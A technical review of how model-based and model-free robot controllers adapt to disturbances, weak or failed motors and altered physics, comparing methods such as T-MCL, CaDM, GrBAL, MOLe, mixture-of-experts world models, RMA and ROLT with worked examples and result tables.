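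Physics justifies this assumption for short steps if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Over a step of duration h, the state changes by

h·v(a) + h·w(d) + terms of order h²

where v is the effect of the action and w the effect of the disturbance d. Switching from a to a′ changes the first term and leaves the second alone. The two effects interact only in the smaller terms, because the action moves the robot slightly and the disturbance then acts on it in a different place.

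CaDM, RIA and DALI need training data from varied contexts, but the additive rule can correct for a push absent from the training data. Under plain MPC, such a push leaves a constant offset. The additive rule can remove this offset because the planner can add the observed error d to its next prediction and aim at g − d instead of the goal g. Control engineers have long used similar corrections in offset-free MPC.

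Balestriero and colleagues tested the rule on images from simulators. On a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid, the uncorrected model explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes. Applying the rule to the same model raised this to 86–96%. Reaching 90–94% on an underwater vehicle took 16 times as much training data. When a hidden load pulled on the palm of the simulated hand, the model explained 87–89% of the variance with the rule and 39–40% without it.

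A planner then used the rule to choose actions in hindsight. After one movement, it had to find an action that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35% to 69% of cases with the rule and in 9% to 25% without it. A planner given the true simulator but not the outcome succeeded in 14% to 23%.

A real robot cannot replay a moment, so the correction is useful for control only if the disturbance persists. When one fault lasted for three steps, the correction raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed independently at every step, the correction changed success rates by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it reduced them by 4 to 15 points.

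### Why the additive rule fails on a weak motor

A weak or dead motor scales the effect of the robot's command rather than adding a separate force, so the prediction error depends on the action. Suppose a motor has fallen to half strength and the model still predicts s′ = s + a. When the robot applies a = 1, it moves 0.5 instead of the predicted 1, an error of −0.5. The table shows what happens if the rule applies this same error to other actions.

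| Next action | True movement | Model alone | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The rule is exact if the robot repeats its last action, a, and still helps if the robot pushes harder in the same direction. It makes the prediction worse if the robot stands still or reverses. If the motor works at a fraction b of its normal strength, the model's error for the next action, a′, is (1 − b)a′ and the rule's error is (1 − b)(a′ − a). The rule therefore helps only if a′ has the same sign as a and is more than half as large.

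If a motor is completely dead, the rule can also make the commands grow until they reach the motor's limit. Suppose the robot is 8 centimetres from its goal. It commands a movement of 8 centimetres but stays where it is, so the rule carries over an error of −8. The planner then commands 16 to compensate, then 24, and so on. Plain MPC would keep commanding 8, which also wouldn't move the robot but would be less dangerous if the motor suddenly recovered.

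Balestriero and colleagues predicted and measured this kind of failure. They gradually changed a fault from a constant offset in the command to one that scales the command, and divided the rule's squared error by that of the best prediction made without seeing the outcome. In theory, this ratio is 0 for a pure offset, 0.5 halfway and 2 for pure scaling. The 2 follows from the formula above, because for two independent actions drawn evenly around zero, the average of (a′ − a)² is twice the average of a′². For the simulated hand, the measured ratios were 0.50 halfway and 2.01 for pure scaling. With a learned model, the rule explained at most 11% of the variance under a pure scaling fault, compared with 41% to 42% for the same model without the rule.

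A single movement is not enough to identify which kind of fault has occurred. If a = 1 moves the robot 0.5, the cause could be a half-strength motor or a constant push of −0.5. A second action of a = 2 would distinguish them, since the robot would move 1 with the weak motor and 1.5 with the push. Bayesian inference would treat the two faults as separate contexts and use both movements to compare them. A context encoder could learn to do the same if its training included both kinds of fault.

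Contact with objects causes another failure. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, a small disturbance can determine whether the pusher touches the block. Even with perfect average predictions, the rule explained between −44% and 6% of the variance in the block's velocity, compared with 20% to 39% for predictions that ignored the outcome. A negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Legged robots make and break contact with the ground at every stride, so a crippled leg could combine both problems, although none of these experiments included a walking robot.

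## Do several specialised predictors work better than one?

In simulated tests from 2020, a model with several specialised predictors earned far higher returns under altered physics than models with a single predictor. The extra predictors helped only when training made each one specialise in some of the physical conditions and the planner chose one suited to the robot's current condition.

### How training divides the work

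Seo and colleagues call their method trajectory-wise multiple choice learning (T-MCL). A shared backbone network processes the current state and action and passes its output to H prediction heads. Each head is a single linear layer that predicts a Gaussian for the next state. Every head also receives the vector z from a context encoder like the one in CaDM.

The loss compares the heads on M transitions from the same trajectory and counts only the error of the best head:

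average over segments of: min over h of [ −(1/M) Σ log f_h(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z_i) ]

Here f_h is the probability density that head h assigns to the recorded next state. A training step updates the winning head, the backbone and the encoder, but not the other heads. The experiments used H = 3 heads and M = 10 transitions, sampled at random from the trajectory because consecutive ones made training less stable.

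This winner-takes-all rule is the basis of multiple choice learning, a family of methods that *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (2024) traces back to 2012. It suits problems where one input has several plausible answers. For example, a single predictor settles on 0 for the push that moves half of the robots to +1 and the other half to −1. If two heads start at 0.1 and −0.1, the first is closer to every +1 and the second to every −1, so the rule trains each head on only one outcome. Each head moves to its own outcome, and the squared error falls from about 1 to 0.

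Poor initial predictions can prevent the heads from specialising. If the heads start by predicting 0.5 and 3, the first is closer to both outcomes, so it receives every update and settles on 0, while the second never learns. *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) describes this problem, known as collapse, but it did not occur in the paper's audio experiments. Seo and colleagues trained all the heads on all the data for the first three of ten rounds so that each could predict reasonably well before specialising. This probably also made collapse less likely.

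During operation, the weights stay fixed and the planner uses the head with the lowest squared error over roughly the last ten steps. Like PETS, the method also uses an ensemble, in this case five separately trained models with three heads each.

### One assignment by hand

Suppose head 1 predicts that a push will move the robot 1.0 and head 2 predicts 0.5. The motor is weak, and the push actually moves the robot 0.6 on average. The training segment contains three noisy recordings of the push.

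| Recorded movement | Squared error, head 1 | Squared error, head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.03 |

If both heads predict the same variance, the one with the smaller squared error has the lower loss. Here that is head 2, so only head 2 is trained on the whole segment. A gradient step of size 0.25 moves its prediction from 0.5 to about 0.57, while head 1's prediction stays at 1.0.

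Choosing a head for each transition separately would assign the first recording to head 1 and pull that head's prediction towards 0.8, although all three recordings come from the same weak motor. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, a single recording would go to head 1 about 23% of the time, but the average of ten recordings would go there only 0.9% of the time.

### Which head learned which body

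Seo and colleagues counted how often each head predicted the training trajectories from each environment most accurately. The table gives the percentages for heads 1, 2 and 3. The numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 on one body does not correspond to head 1 on the other.

| Mass | CartPole | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.3 / 4.7 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 73.6 / 26.4 / 0.0 |
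| 1.50 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 99.8 | 2.0 / 2.1 / 95.9 |
| 2.50 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.7 / 86.9 / 12.4 |

On CartPole, the heads divided the masses into light, medium and heavy without any labels. The division was less clear on HalfCheetah, where head 2 was chosen for most trajectories at the heaviest mass and a quarter of those at 0.50, but almost none at 1.50, which lies between them. Seo and colleagues describe choosing a head as finding the nearest cluster of environments, but a cluster need not be a continuous range of masses.

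They also trained a version on Hopper, a one-legged robot, that chose the winner from a single transition (M = 1). Head 1 won 46% to 53% of the data at every mass, head 2 won 27% to 30% and head 3 won 20% to 24%, so the heads had not divided the data by mass. They may instead have specialised in different parts of the hop, such as flight and landing, which occur at every mass. Choosing the winner from longer segments separated the masses better and gave higher returns on unseen masses.

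### Returns on unseen bodies

T-MCL outperformed every other model-based method in all six test environments. On HalfCheetah with unseen masses, its average return was 19,280, compared with 2,224 for PETS. On CrippledAnt, its return was 3.5 times that of CaDM. The CaDM baseline is the closest comparison for judging what specialised heads add to an encoder, because it combined a context encoder with a PETS ensemble and so resembled T-MCL with only one head.

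Each result averages only three training runs. The HalfCheetah figure also averages over very light and very heavy bodies. A light body can run much faster than a heavy one, so very high returns at low masses could hide a smaller improvement at high masses.

The researchers then removed parts of the method and tested the remainder on unseen HalfCheetah bodies.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| PETS with several heads, but no specialising loss, encoder or choice of head | No better than PETS |
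| T-MCL that plans with the average of the heads | Much worse than full T-MCL |
| T-MCL without the context encoder | Much worse than full T-MCL, but better than PETS |

Averaging the heads during planning brings back the fault of the single predictor, even if each head is correct for its own context.

The encoder and the heads may correct different kinds of error. According to the paper's description, the encoder's vector joins the backbone's output just before the head's single linear layer, so for a given history it can only add the same offset to the head's mean prediction for every action. Switching heads can also change how strongly the robot is predicted to respond to each action. That change is needed to correct for a weak motor, whereas a constant push requires only an offset. The ablations don't test this explanation.

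### The number of heads

Three heads gave the best returns on HalfCheetah out of the numbers tested (2, 3, 4, 5 and 8). With more than three, trajectories from similar bodies ended up in different heads, leaving each head with less data to learn from. The 100 trajectories collected during training come to about 33 per head with three heads and 12 or 13 with eight.

Seo and colleagues chose H and M by how cleanly the heads divided the training trajectories. A designer can do this without seeing the test bodies, but has to know which environment each trajectory came from. The best number of heads also depends on the training contexts. Three heads suited four training masses, and a robot that may encounter ice, loads and broken joints would probably need more.

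Guo and colleagues object that T-MCL is hard to use on constantly changing terrain because it has to choose a head for each new environment. If two heads are equally wrong in each other's context, the planner switches only after more than half of the window comes from the new conditions, which takes about five steps. If the ground changes every five steps, the planner will nearly always use the wrong head. A single head with a context encoder would also respond late, because the encoder needs a few steps of new data. The T-MCL tests did not measure this delay because they had no mid-episode changes.

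### What can the heads offer when the fourth leg fails?

In CrippledAnt, training covers failures of only three of the legs, so every head has learned that the fourth one works.

For example, suppose a simplified ant's forward movement is the sum of the commands to its working legs, a₁ to a₄. A head that has learned the failure of leg 1 predicts a₂ + a₃ + a₄. If leg 4 fails instead, the true movement is a₁ + a₂ + a₃, so the prediction is wrong by a₄ − a₁. If the commands are independent and vary around zero with variance 1, the average squared error is 2. A single predictor trained on failures of legs 1, 2 and 3 would predict the average movement across them, with an error of 4/3. A model of the undamaged ant would have an error of 1.

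On these assumptions, specialising makes the prediction worse for a new failure. But the commands to a walking robot's legs are not independent. If legs 1 and 4 always receive the same command, as diagonally opposite legs might in a trot, a₄ − a₁ is 0 and the head for leg 1 predicts perfectly. Choosing the head with the lowest recent error would then select that head. Its predictions would stay accurate only while the planner kept to such a gait, and the planner might switch to another because the model still predicts that leg 4 does useful work.

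T-MCL did much better than CaDM on CrippledAnt, which shows that specialised heads can help with an unseen failure but doesn't show how they help. Three-legged gaits may be similar enough that a plan made with the wrong head still works tolerably well. The encoder may also have corrected some of the error. Seo and colleagues do not report which heads the planner chose in this test.

### Switching between models in adaptive control

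The idea of choosing the most accurate of several models is older than deep learning. Seo and colleagues took it from Narendra and Balakrishnan's 1994 paper, *Improving transient response of adaptive control systems using multiple models and switching*. Adaptive controllers, which correct their estimates of a system's parameters while the system runs, often perform poorly at first. Narendra and Balakrishnan ran several models side by side, identical except for their initial parameter estimates, and switched between them. They added tuning to the switching in a 1997 paper.

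Han and Narendra (2011), in *Second Level Adaptation Using Multiple Models*, explain how the two steps work together. Each model i has a running score, the total of its squared prediction errors:

J_i = ∫ ‖e_i‖² dt

The controller uses such a score to choose a model, switches to it for a fast, rough correction, then tunes a copy of it for a slower, finer one. T-MCL uses a similar score over a short window but has no tuning step. It also lacks the older method's stability guarantee, which applies to linear systems and requires a minimum time between switches.

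Han and Narendra point out that the number of fixed models needed to ensure that one is close to the true system grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters. If four values cover one parameter well enough, three parameters need 64 models. An ant with eight motors, each either working or broken, has 256 possible conditions.

Their alternative is to blend the models. The earlier robot's motor runs at 30% of normal strength. If the only available models are of a normal motor (+1) and a reversed one (−1), neither fits, but a blend of 65% normal and 35% reversed gives exactly 0.3. A system with n unknown parameters needs only n + 1 models, provided the true values lie in the models' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. In a simulation of an unstable system with two rapidly changing parameters, blending three adaptive models followed the target much better than switching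 between 17 fixed models. It also outperformed switching and tuning with nine fixed and two adaptive models. *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing* (Kuipers and Ioannou) similarly mixes controllers instead of switching between them.

The convex hull also explains why failure of the fourth leg is hard to predict. In the simplified ant, each head has four weights, one per leg, with a 0 for the leg that failed in its training data. All three heads have a weight of 1 for leg 4, so every weighted average of them does too, and none can represent that leg failing. The unseen HalfCheetah masses also lie outside the training range, but there the nearest head differs from the test case only in the amount of mass.

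Negative weights would allow a blend to leave the convex hull. The Kalman filter in Levy and colleagues' off-road vehicle does something similar when it adjusts the mixture of last layers, although the weights need not be negative. Even negative weights fail in the simplified ant, because weights that sum to 1 still give leg 4 a weight of 1.

### Adding a model when none fits

A robot could instead create a new predictor for a new failure. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) proposed a method for this called MOLe. It starts with one meta-trained model and can add others while the robot operates. Unlike GrBAL, it doesn't reset the models after each update, so they keep what they have learned.

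At each step, MOLe calculates the probability that each model fits the present conditions:

existing model i: proportional to p_i(recent data) × n_i

new model: proportional to p_new(recent data) × α

Here p measures how well the model predicts the robot's recent transitions, and n_i is the number of past steps assigned to model i. The constant α controls how readily MOLe adds models. This rule, called the Chinese restaurant process, divides data among an unknown number of groups. To create the candidate new model, MOLe copies the meta-trained model and updates the copy on nearby data.

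Suppose a robot has spent 100 steps with one model when a leg fails. The recent data have a probability density of 0.001 under that model and 0.2 under the candidate. Multiplying the first density by the 100 steps and the second by α = 1 gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the candidate has a probability of two thirds and MOLe keeps it. After 400 steps with the old model, the products would be 0.4 and 0.2, and MOLe would need stronger evidence to keep the candidate. Every model then takes a gradient step scaled by its probability, and the planner uses the model that best predicts the recent data.

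Nagabandi and colleagues tested the meta-learning method MOLe on simulated robots. When a cheetah ran over varied slopes, MOLe used a single model throughout, and the other meta-learning methods performed about as well. Separate models mattered more for motor faults. The cheetah had trained with one faulty motor at a time, but in some tests all its motors changed at once. When every motor stayed reversed for the whole trial, continuing to update one model worked well. When the faults came and went, that model adapted to the latest condition and lost accuracy in the earlier ones.

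MOLe benefited from remembering earlier conditions when a six-legged crawler alternated between normal and crippled legs every 500 steps. It recognised the switches and improved each time a condition returned. In another test, which also included turns, the single continually updated model's performance was within 10% of MOLe's during the first 500 steps of normal walking, but 200% lower during the last 500.

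MOLe could in principle learn the failure of the ant's fourth leg, because its models can move away from everything they learned in training. But the robot must act on poor predictions while the new model learns, and the tests don't include a direct comparison with T-MCL.

### Mixtures of experts in recent world models

In work from 2025 and 2026, specialised predictors mostly appear under the name "mixture of experts". A gating network sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. The experts often specialise in differences that are visible in the state or supplied by the designer, which is easier than identifying a hidden context.

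*Prismatic World Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for movements that change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. The model predicts with a weighted sum of four specialised predictors, and a constraint keeps their outputs at right angles so that they do not duplicate one another. The researchers trained simulated humanoids in one physics engine and tested them without further training in MuJoCo, where contacts are stiffer.

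| Model | Return in training engine | Return in MuJoCo | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 297 | 155 | 12% |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 402 | 242 | 24% |
| Mixture with the constraint | 438 | 386 | 88% |

Most of the improvement in success came from the constraint rather than from having several experts. The number of experts also mattered little, unlike in T-MCL. One reason may be that the weighted sum lets every expert learn from every example, so adding experts does not divide the data.

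Li and colleagues suggest that the gate can respond to changed friction by adjusting the experts' weights. But for a single task, the gate receives only the current encoded state and action. Two robots with different hidden faults but the same encoded state and action would therefore get the same weights and the same prediction. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conditions its experts on the task, but a robot with a hidden fault has no equivalent label identifying the fault. The model achieved an average success rate of 74.5% on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

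Among recent models, *MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to T-MCL. It predicts how objects move when a robot handles them, and has one expert for pushing rigid objects, one for pushing soft objects and one for grasping soft objects. A gate uses eight steps of history to select one expert. Unlike T-MCL's heads, the experts have categories fixed by the designer, and the gate learns from labelled examples. The table gives the prediction error in each category for networks of about the same total size.

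| Model | Rigid, pushed | Soft, pushed | Soft, grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Weighted average of experts, no labels for the gate | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| One chosen expert, labels for the gate | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

Choosing one of several experts gave 14% to 30% less error than using the single-expert model. The comparison with the weighted average doesn't separate the benefit of choosing one expert from the benefit of the labels, because it changes both. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MoRE doesn't explicitly represent mass or friction and may fail to distinguish an empty bottle from a full one.

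*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) applies this idea to legged robots with failed motors, but its experts are policies, not dynamics models. Each expert specialises in a particular motor failure, and a separate fault detector selects the one that controls the robot. Only the selected expert runs at each step, so extra experts add little computation, but each additional failure covered requires more parameters. A failure not covered in training would have no expert of its own.

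## How do the methods compare with each other and with policies that use no model?

Published rankings of these methods contradict each other. GrBAL, which fine-tunes a meta-trained model at every step, performed best in its developers' 2018 tests. When Lee and colleagues ran its public code two years later, it scored below a model that never adapts. Their method, CaDM, performed best in that comparison, but Seo and colleagues later found that CaDM did not consistently beat PETS.

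Policies that act without a planning model also lose performance when the physics changes. They usually need far more training data than methods that plan with a model, although a fast simulator can supply it. At least one recent policy keeps a robot walking after joint failures that never occurred in training.

### GrBAL against a model that never adapts

The table gives Lee and colleagues' average returns over five runs. The fixed model is their plain network, which keeps the same parameters throughout the test. ReBAL is the version of GrBAL that adapts through a recurrent network's memory.

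| Body | Training, fixed | Training, GrBAL | Moderate, fixed | Moderate, GrBAL | Moderate, ReBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 177 | 118 | 125 | 88 | 48 |
| Pendulum | −419 | −727 | −928 | −1,028 | −861 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,561 | 117 | 1,027 | −44 | 658 |
| Ant | 646 | 55 | 520 | 47 | 73 |
| HalfCheetah with a crippled joint | 1,005 | 152 | 870 | −9 | 905 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,120 | −63 | 1,004 | −563 | 86 |

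GrBAL scored lower than the fixed model on all six bodies, even in the training range, so unseen contexts can't be the main cause of its low scores. The ant it controlled seems to have barely moved. The reward for Ant includes a bonus of 0.05 per step, so an ant that stands still scores 50 in a 1,000-step episode, and GrBAL scored 55 and 47. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, and its reward includes a small penalty for effort. Random commands that took it nowhere would score about −100 per episode, and GrBAL scored −44.

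These returns come from a controller that never learned to run, so they provide little evidence about whether fine-tuning helps a model that can already control the robot.

Of the two meta-learning methods, GrBAL did better overall in the 2018 tests, but ReBAL beat it on five of the six bodies here. ReBAL also beat the fixed model by 833 to 577 in the extreme test with a crippled joint, so adaptation sometimes helped.

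### Which explanations can be checked?

The three papers differ in many settings at once.

| Setting | GrBAL paper (2018) | CaDM paper (2020) | T-MCL paper (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for the cheetah | MPPI, 2,500 sequences of 15 steps | Cross-entropy method, 200 sequences of 30 steps; for GrBAL, 10 or 30 steps | Cross-entropy method, 200 sequences of 30 steps |
| Training data | 1.5 to 3 hours | 200 episodes, up to 200,000 steps | 100 episodes, up to 100,000 steps |
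| Training contexts for the cheetah | Failed joints, slopes or floating blocks | 25 combinations of mass and damping, or failed joints | Four masses |
| Test results | Normalised returns | Raw returns | Raw returns |

Normalisation can't explain the contradiction. Dividing every method's return on a task by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

Chance variation between runs can't explain it either. For n runs with standard deviation s, a 95% confidence interval for the average is

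average ± t · s / √n

where t depends on the number of runs. The half-width is 1.24s for five runs and 2.48s for three. On HalfCheetah in the moderate test, this gives GrBAL a range of −177 to 89 and the fixed model a range of about 820 to 1,230. More runs would not have closed that gap.

The difference in tasks is also an unlikely cause. Lee and colleagues built the cheetah with a crippled joint by modifying the GrBAL paper's public code, and the task closely resembles one of that paper's tests. GrBAL still scored only 152 on it in the training range.

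The data budgets are harder to compare because one paper reports hours and the other reports steps. If a step lasts 0.01 seconds, as the GrBAL paper's reward function implies for the cheetah, 1.5 to 3 hours is 540,000 to 1,080,000 steps, far more than the other paper's 200,000. If a step lasts 0.05 seconds, a common value for the simulated ant, it is 108,000 to 216,000 steps, and the budgets are about equal. A shortage of data could hurt meta-learning more than ordinary training, so it remains a possible explanation.

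The planner and the update settings also remain possible causes. Lee and colleagues used an adaptation window of 16 steps for GrBAL, half the original length for the cheetah. They list a learning rate of 0.01. If this is the step size of the online update, it matches the original setting for the cheetah but is ten times the one for the ant. They do not say whether the GrBAL runs used their own planner or the one in the public code. Testing these causes would require new runs that change one setting at a time.

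Lee and colleagues also added their context encoder to ReBAL, and the combination did worse overall than the same encoder added to the plain model or to PETS. This suggests that the problem lay in ReBAL's underlying model or its training.

Results from other papers give GrBAL only limited support. Seo and colleagues report that neither GrBAL nor ReBAL improved significantly on PETS. Ignasi Clavera and Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the GrBAL paper, also worked on this later study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization*, from a separate team, also found low returns for GrBAL's approach. However, each of these papers proposes a competing method, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Both papers also made their comparisons under new conditions rather than replicating the original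 experiment.

### Why the context encoder stopped helping

A small number of discrete contexts is not enough to explain CaDM's inconsistent results, which Seo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning contexts from "a discrete number of training environments". The contexts in the CaDM paper were also discrete. Its training list had 25 combinations of five masses and five damping values for HalfCheetah and only four mass factors for Ant, yet the encoder roughly doubled the return on Ant.

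The spacing of the training masses is a more plausible cause. For HalfCheetah, the CaDM paper's training masses are only 0.10 to 0.15 apart, while the T-MCL paper's four masses cover a tenfold range with a wide gap in the middle. An encoder trained on closely spaced masses can learn a smooth relation between how a body moves and its mass. With four widely spaced masses, it can reduce the training error by learning to tell the four bodies apart, and the data don't determine what vector it should produce for a fifth.

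SlimHumanoid provides a rough check because both papers train it on the same five masses and test it on the same new ones. The main difference is that the CaDM paper also varies the damping. Even in that paper, the encoder's gain over PETS on SlimHumanoid was too small to be meaningful, so the later finding is unsurprising for this robot.

Seo and colleagues also collected half as many episodes as in the earlier paper, but made 50 passes over the data after each round of collection instead of five. If they trained the CaDM baseline in the same way, it could more easily have overfit to a few masses.

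The smaller number of runs matters more here than it did for GrBAL. With three runs instead of five, the confidence interval is twice as wide for the same standard deviation, and many of the encoder's gains were already modest. The exception is HalfCheetah, where the encoder's interval in the earlier paper is about 5,230 to 8,940, far above the 1,680 to 2,360 for PETS.

Kimin Lee and Younggyo Seo share first authorship of both papers, so they had no obvious reason to run CaDM badly. Its weaker results probably reflect the new contexts and training settings. Both sets of results can be correct for the conditions in which they were measured.

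### Policies without a planning model lose performance too

Lee and colleagues also tested Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model-free algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. PPO was not robust on HalfCheetah either. Its return fell from 2,043 in the training range to 808 in the moderate test and 574 in the extreme one, losses of 60% and 72%. PETS, which uses a learned dynamics model, lost 54% and 67% in the same tests.

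A policy can use a context vector just as a model can. The researchers gave the vector from CaDM's encoder to PPO as an extra input. The table gives average returns in the moderate test.

| Body | PPO | PPO with context vector | PETS with context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 199 | 198 | 187 |
| Pendulum | −1,113 | −280 | −706 |
| HalfCheetah | 808 | 1,224 | 7,087 |
| Ant | 149 | 229 | 2,121 |
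| HalfCheetah with a crippled joint | 1,224 | 1,454 | 2,619 |
| SlimHumanoid | 3,761 | 4,976 | 904 |

The vector raised PPO's average on every body except CartPole, where the score was already close to its maximum of 200. The gain was large on Pendulum and reasonably clear on Ant. On HalfCheetah, the gain of 416 could be due to chance, since the standard deviations between runs were 554 and 630. The vector also did little for relative robustness on HalfCheetah, where PPO still lost 54% of its return in the moderate test.

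The policy's return depends on how the encoder is trained. Lee and colleagues compared their vector with one from an encoder trained to maximise reward. The reward-trained vector gave a return of 642 on HalfCheetah, lower than plain PPO's. A likely reason is that every transition directly shows how the body responded, while a reward depends on the context and on how well the policy acted. Giving PPO the raw history cut its return under moderate changes to 361 on HalfCheetah but improved it to −476 on Pendulum.

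Planning with a model gave much higher returns than PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, but PPO did better on Pendulum and much better on SlimHumanoid. PPO used 5 million steps of data on every body except CartPole, at least 25 times as many as the models used.

Seo and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they compared T-MCL with PEARL, a model-free method that infers a context from trial episodes. T-MCL matched or exceeded PEARL's return on only some tasks. PEARL had an advantage in these tests because it could collect whole trajectories in the altered environment before it was evaluated.

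### Retraining a policy after a hardware fault

A simpler option is to keep training the policy on the damaged robot. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PPO and with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that reuses stored experience. Each policy trained on a healthy simulated ant, then continued training after the ant's right rear leg was damaged. PPO trained for 20 million steps before the fault and 30 million after it, and SAC for 3 million before and 3 million after.

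The experiments tested four faults separately. The first restricted the leg's hip to a small part of its normal range, and the second did the same to the ankle. The third removed half of the lower leg, and the fourth left that half hanging from an unpowered joint. The table gives average returns over 30 runs for policies that kept their pre-fault parameters. Where keeping the stored experience gave a different result from discarding it, the table shows the better of the two.

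| Fault | PPO, at once | PPO, after 300,000 steps | PPO, at the end | SAC, at once | SAC, after 300,000 steps | SAC, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle restricted | 1,200 | 2,139 | 5,578 | 395 | 2,569 | 5,106 |
| Hip restricted | 3,075 | 4,464 | 5,397 | 2,831 | 4,343 | 5,679 |
| Half of lower leg missing | 811 | 2,374 | 5,920 | 44 | 2,312 | 5,514 |
| Half of lower leg hanging | 6,167 | 5,464 | 5,964 | 5,643 | 5,842 | 6,391 |

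PPO and SAC both eventually recovered well from every fault, but slowly. A robot that loses a leg in the field may not be able to keep walking poorly until it recovers. For the ant, 300,000 steps take about four hours of movement at 0.05 seconds per step. After the ankle fault, SAC took 1.2 days to reach a level of performance that took PPO 10.1 days.

Keeping data from before a fault could make recovery worse. After the hip fault, SAC's final return was 1,791 when the researchers reset its network but kept its stored data from the healthy ant, and 5,475 when they also discarded the data. The stored transitions no longer matched the ant's physics, and a dynamics model retrained on a mixture of old and new data could have the same problem.

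Schoepp and colleagues also report that PPO and SAC outperformed GrBAL and ReBAL, with PPO reaching 5.0 to 12.7 times their return after 300,000 steps. For GrBAL and ReBAL, they used a return of about 430 from the GrBAL paper's test of an ant with a crippled leg, rather than running the methods themselves. They advise caution because the environments and faults differ.

Their own results show that the ratios mean little. Immediately after each fault, a SAC policy with freshly reset parameters scored between 711 and 742, well above GrBAL's 430 and matching the 710 of MAML, the third meta-learning method in their comparison. An untrained network is unlikely to walk better than a trained one. The scores are probably this high because the newer version of the ant earns a bonus for every step it stays upright, so the two sets of scores have different baselines.

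The amounts of training data differ even more. PPO's 20 million steps before the fault amount to about 280 hours of movement, compared with 1.5 to 3 hours for GrBAL. The study shows that ordinary algorithms can recover from serious faults given enough time, but not that they beat GrBAL under equal conditions.

### One policy for many conditions

Domain randomization avoids retraining by preparing a policy in advance. The designer trains it in simulation across many randomly varied physical conditions, so that it maximises its average return over them:

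maximise over π: E_c[ return of policy π in context c ]

*Track Any Motions under Any Disturbances* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a typical set of variations, including floor friction from 0.3 to 2.0, joint friction from half to twice its normal value, uneven ground, pushes, and changes to the torso's mass and balance.

If the policy receives only the current state, it has to choose the same action in every context. For example, suppose a robot wants to move 1 unit, and its motor moves it 0.5 or 1.5 times the commanded distance, with equal probability. The average squared miss is

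½(1 − 0.5a)² + ½(1 − 1.5a)²

which is smallest at a = 0.8. The robot then moves either 0.4 or 1.2. If the two strengths were 0.1 and 1.9, the best command would fall to 0.55, although the average strength is still 1. If the motor were equally likely to run forwards or backwards, the best command would be 0.

Wide randomization can make a policy too cautious. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection, as do Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*. Xu and colleagues add that the designer needs expert knowledge, and often trial and error, to choose ranges that cover the conditions of deployment.

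Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the policy information about the context. It trains in two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies the true context c, such as the friction and the payload. An encoder compresses it into a vector, and the policy learns to use that vector:

z = μ(c), a = π(s, z)

A real robot cannot measure c directly, so in the second stage another network learns to compute an estimate ẑ of z from recent states and actions by minimising ‖ẑ − z‖². On the robot, the policy uses ẑ, and the policy's parameters stay fixed.

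In the example, the robot first commands 0.8 and moves 0.4, which reveals a motor strength of 0.5. It has 0.6 left, so it commands 1.2 and reaches the goal. The policy without a context estimate would command 0.48, move 0.24 and approach the goal in ever smaller steps.

Like CaDM, RMA infers the context from recent movement. But CaDM's encoder learns from prediction errors, which a real robot can measure, whereas RMA's encoder learns from the simulator's settings. A designer using RMA therefore first has to simulate the relevant kinds of change. Training gives the estimator no target vector for contexts outside the simulated range.

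### Failures of legs that always worked in training

The hardest case for the specialised models was the failure of a leg that had never failed in training. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (Guo and Gao, 2025) tested this case with a policy called ROLT, a transformer that treats each leg as a separate token, or unit of input. Each token contains the last ten steps of that leg's movement and commands, and the same network processes every leg.

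In one simulated test, a six-legged robot trained with all its motors working and with each of three joint motors disabled in turn. The researchers then disabled each of the other nine thigh and calf motors, one at a time, and told the robot to walk for 20 seconds. The table shows in how many of these nine trials each controller kept the robot upright for the full time.

| Controller | Stayed upright, of 9 failures |
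|---|---|
| RMA, as the researchers implemented it | 2 |
| ROAM, which selects among several trained behaviours | 3 |
| ROLT with a learned label for each leg's position | 5 |
| ROLT | 9 |

Comparison with the version that uses position labels suggests that ROLT succeeded because what it learns from one leg can carry over to another. ROLT infers each leg's position from the previous command instead of using fixed labels, which would let the network learn something different for each leg, such as "the front right leg may fail".

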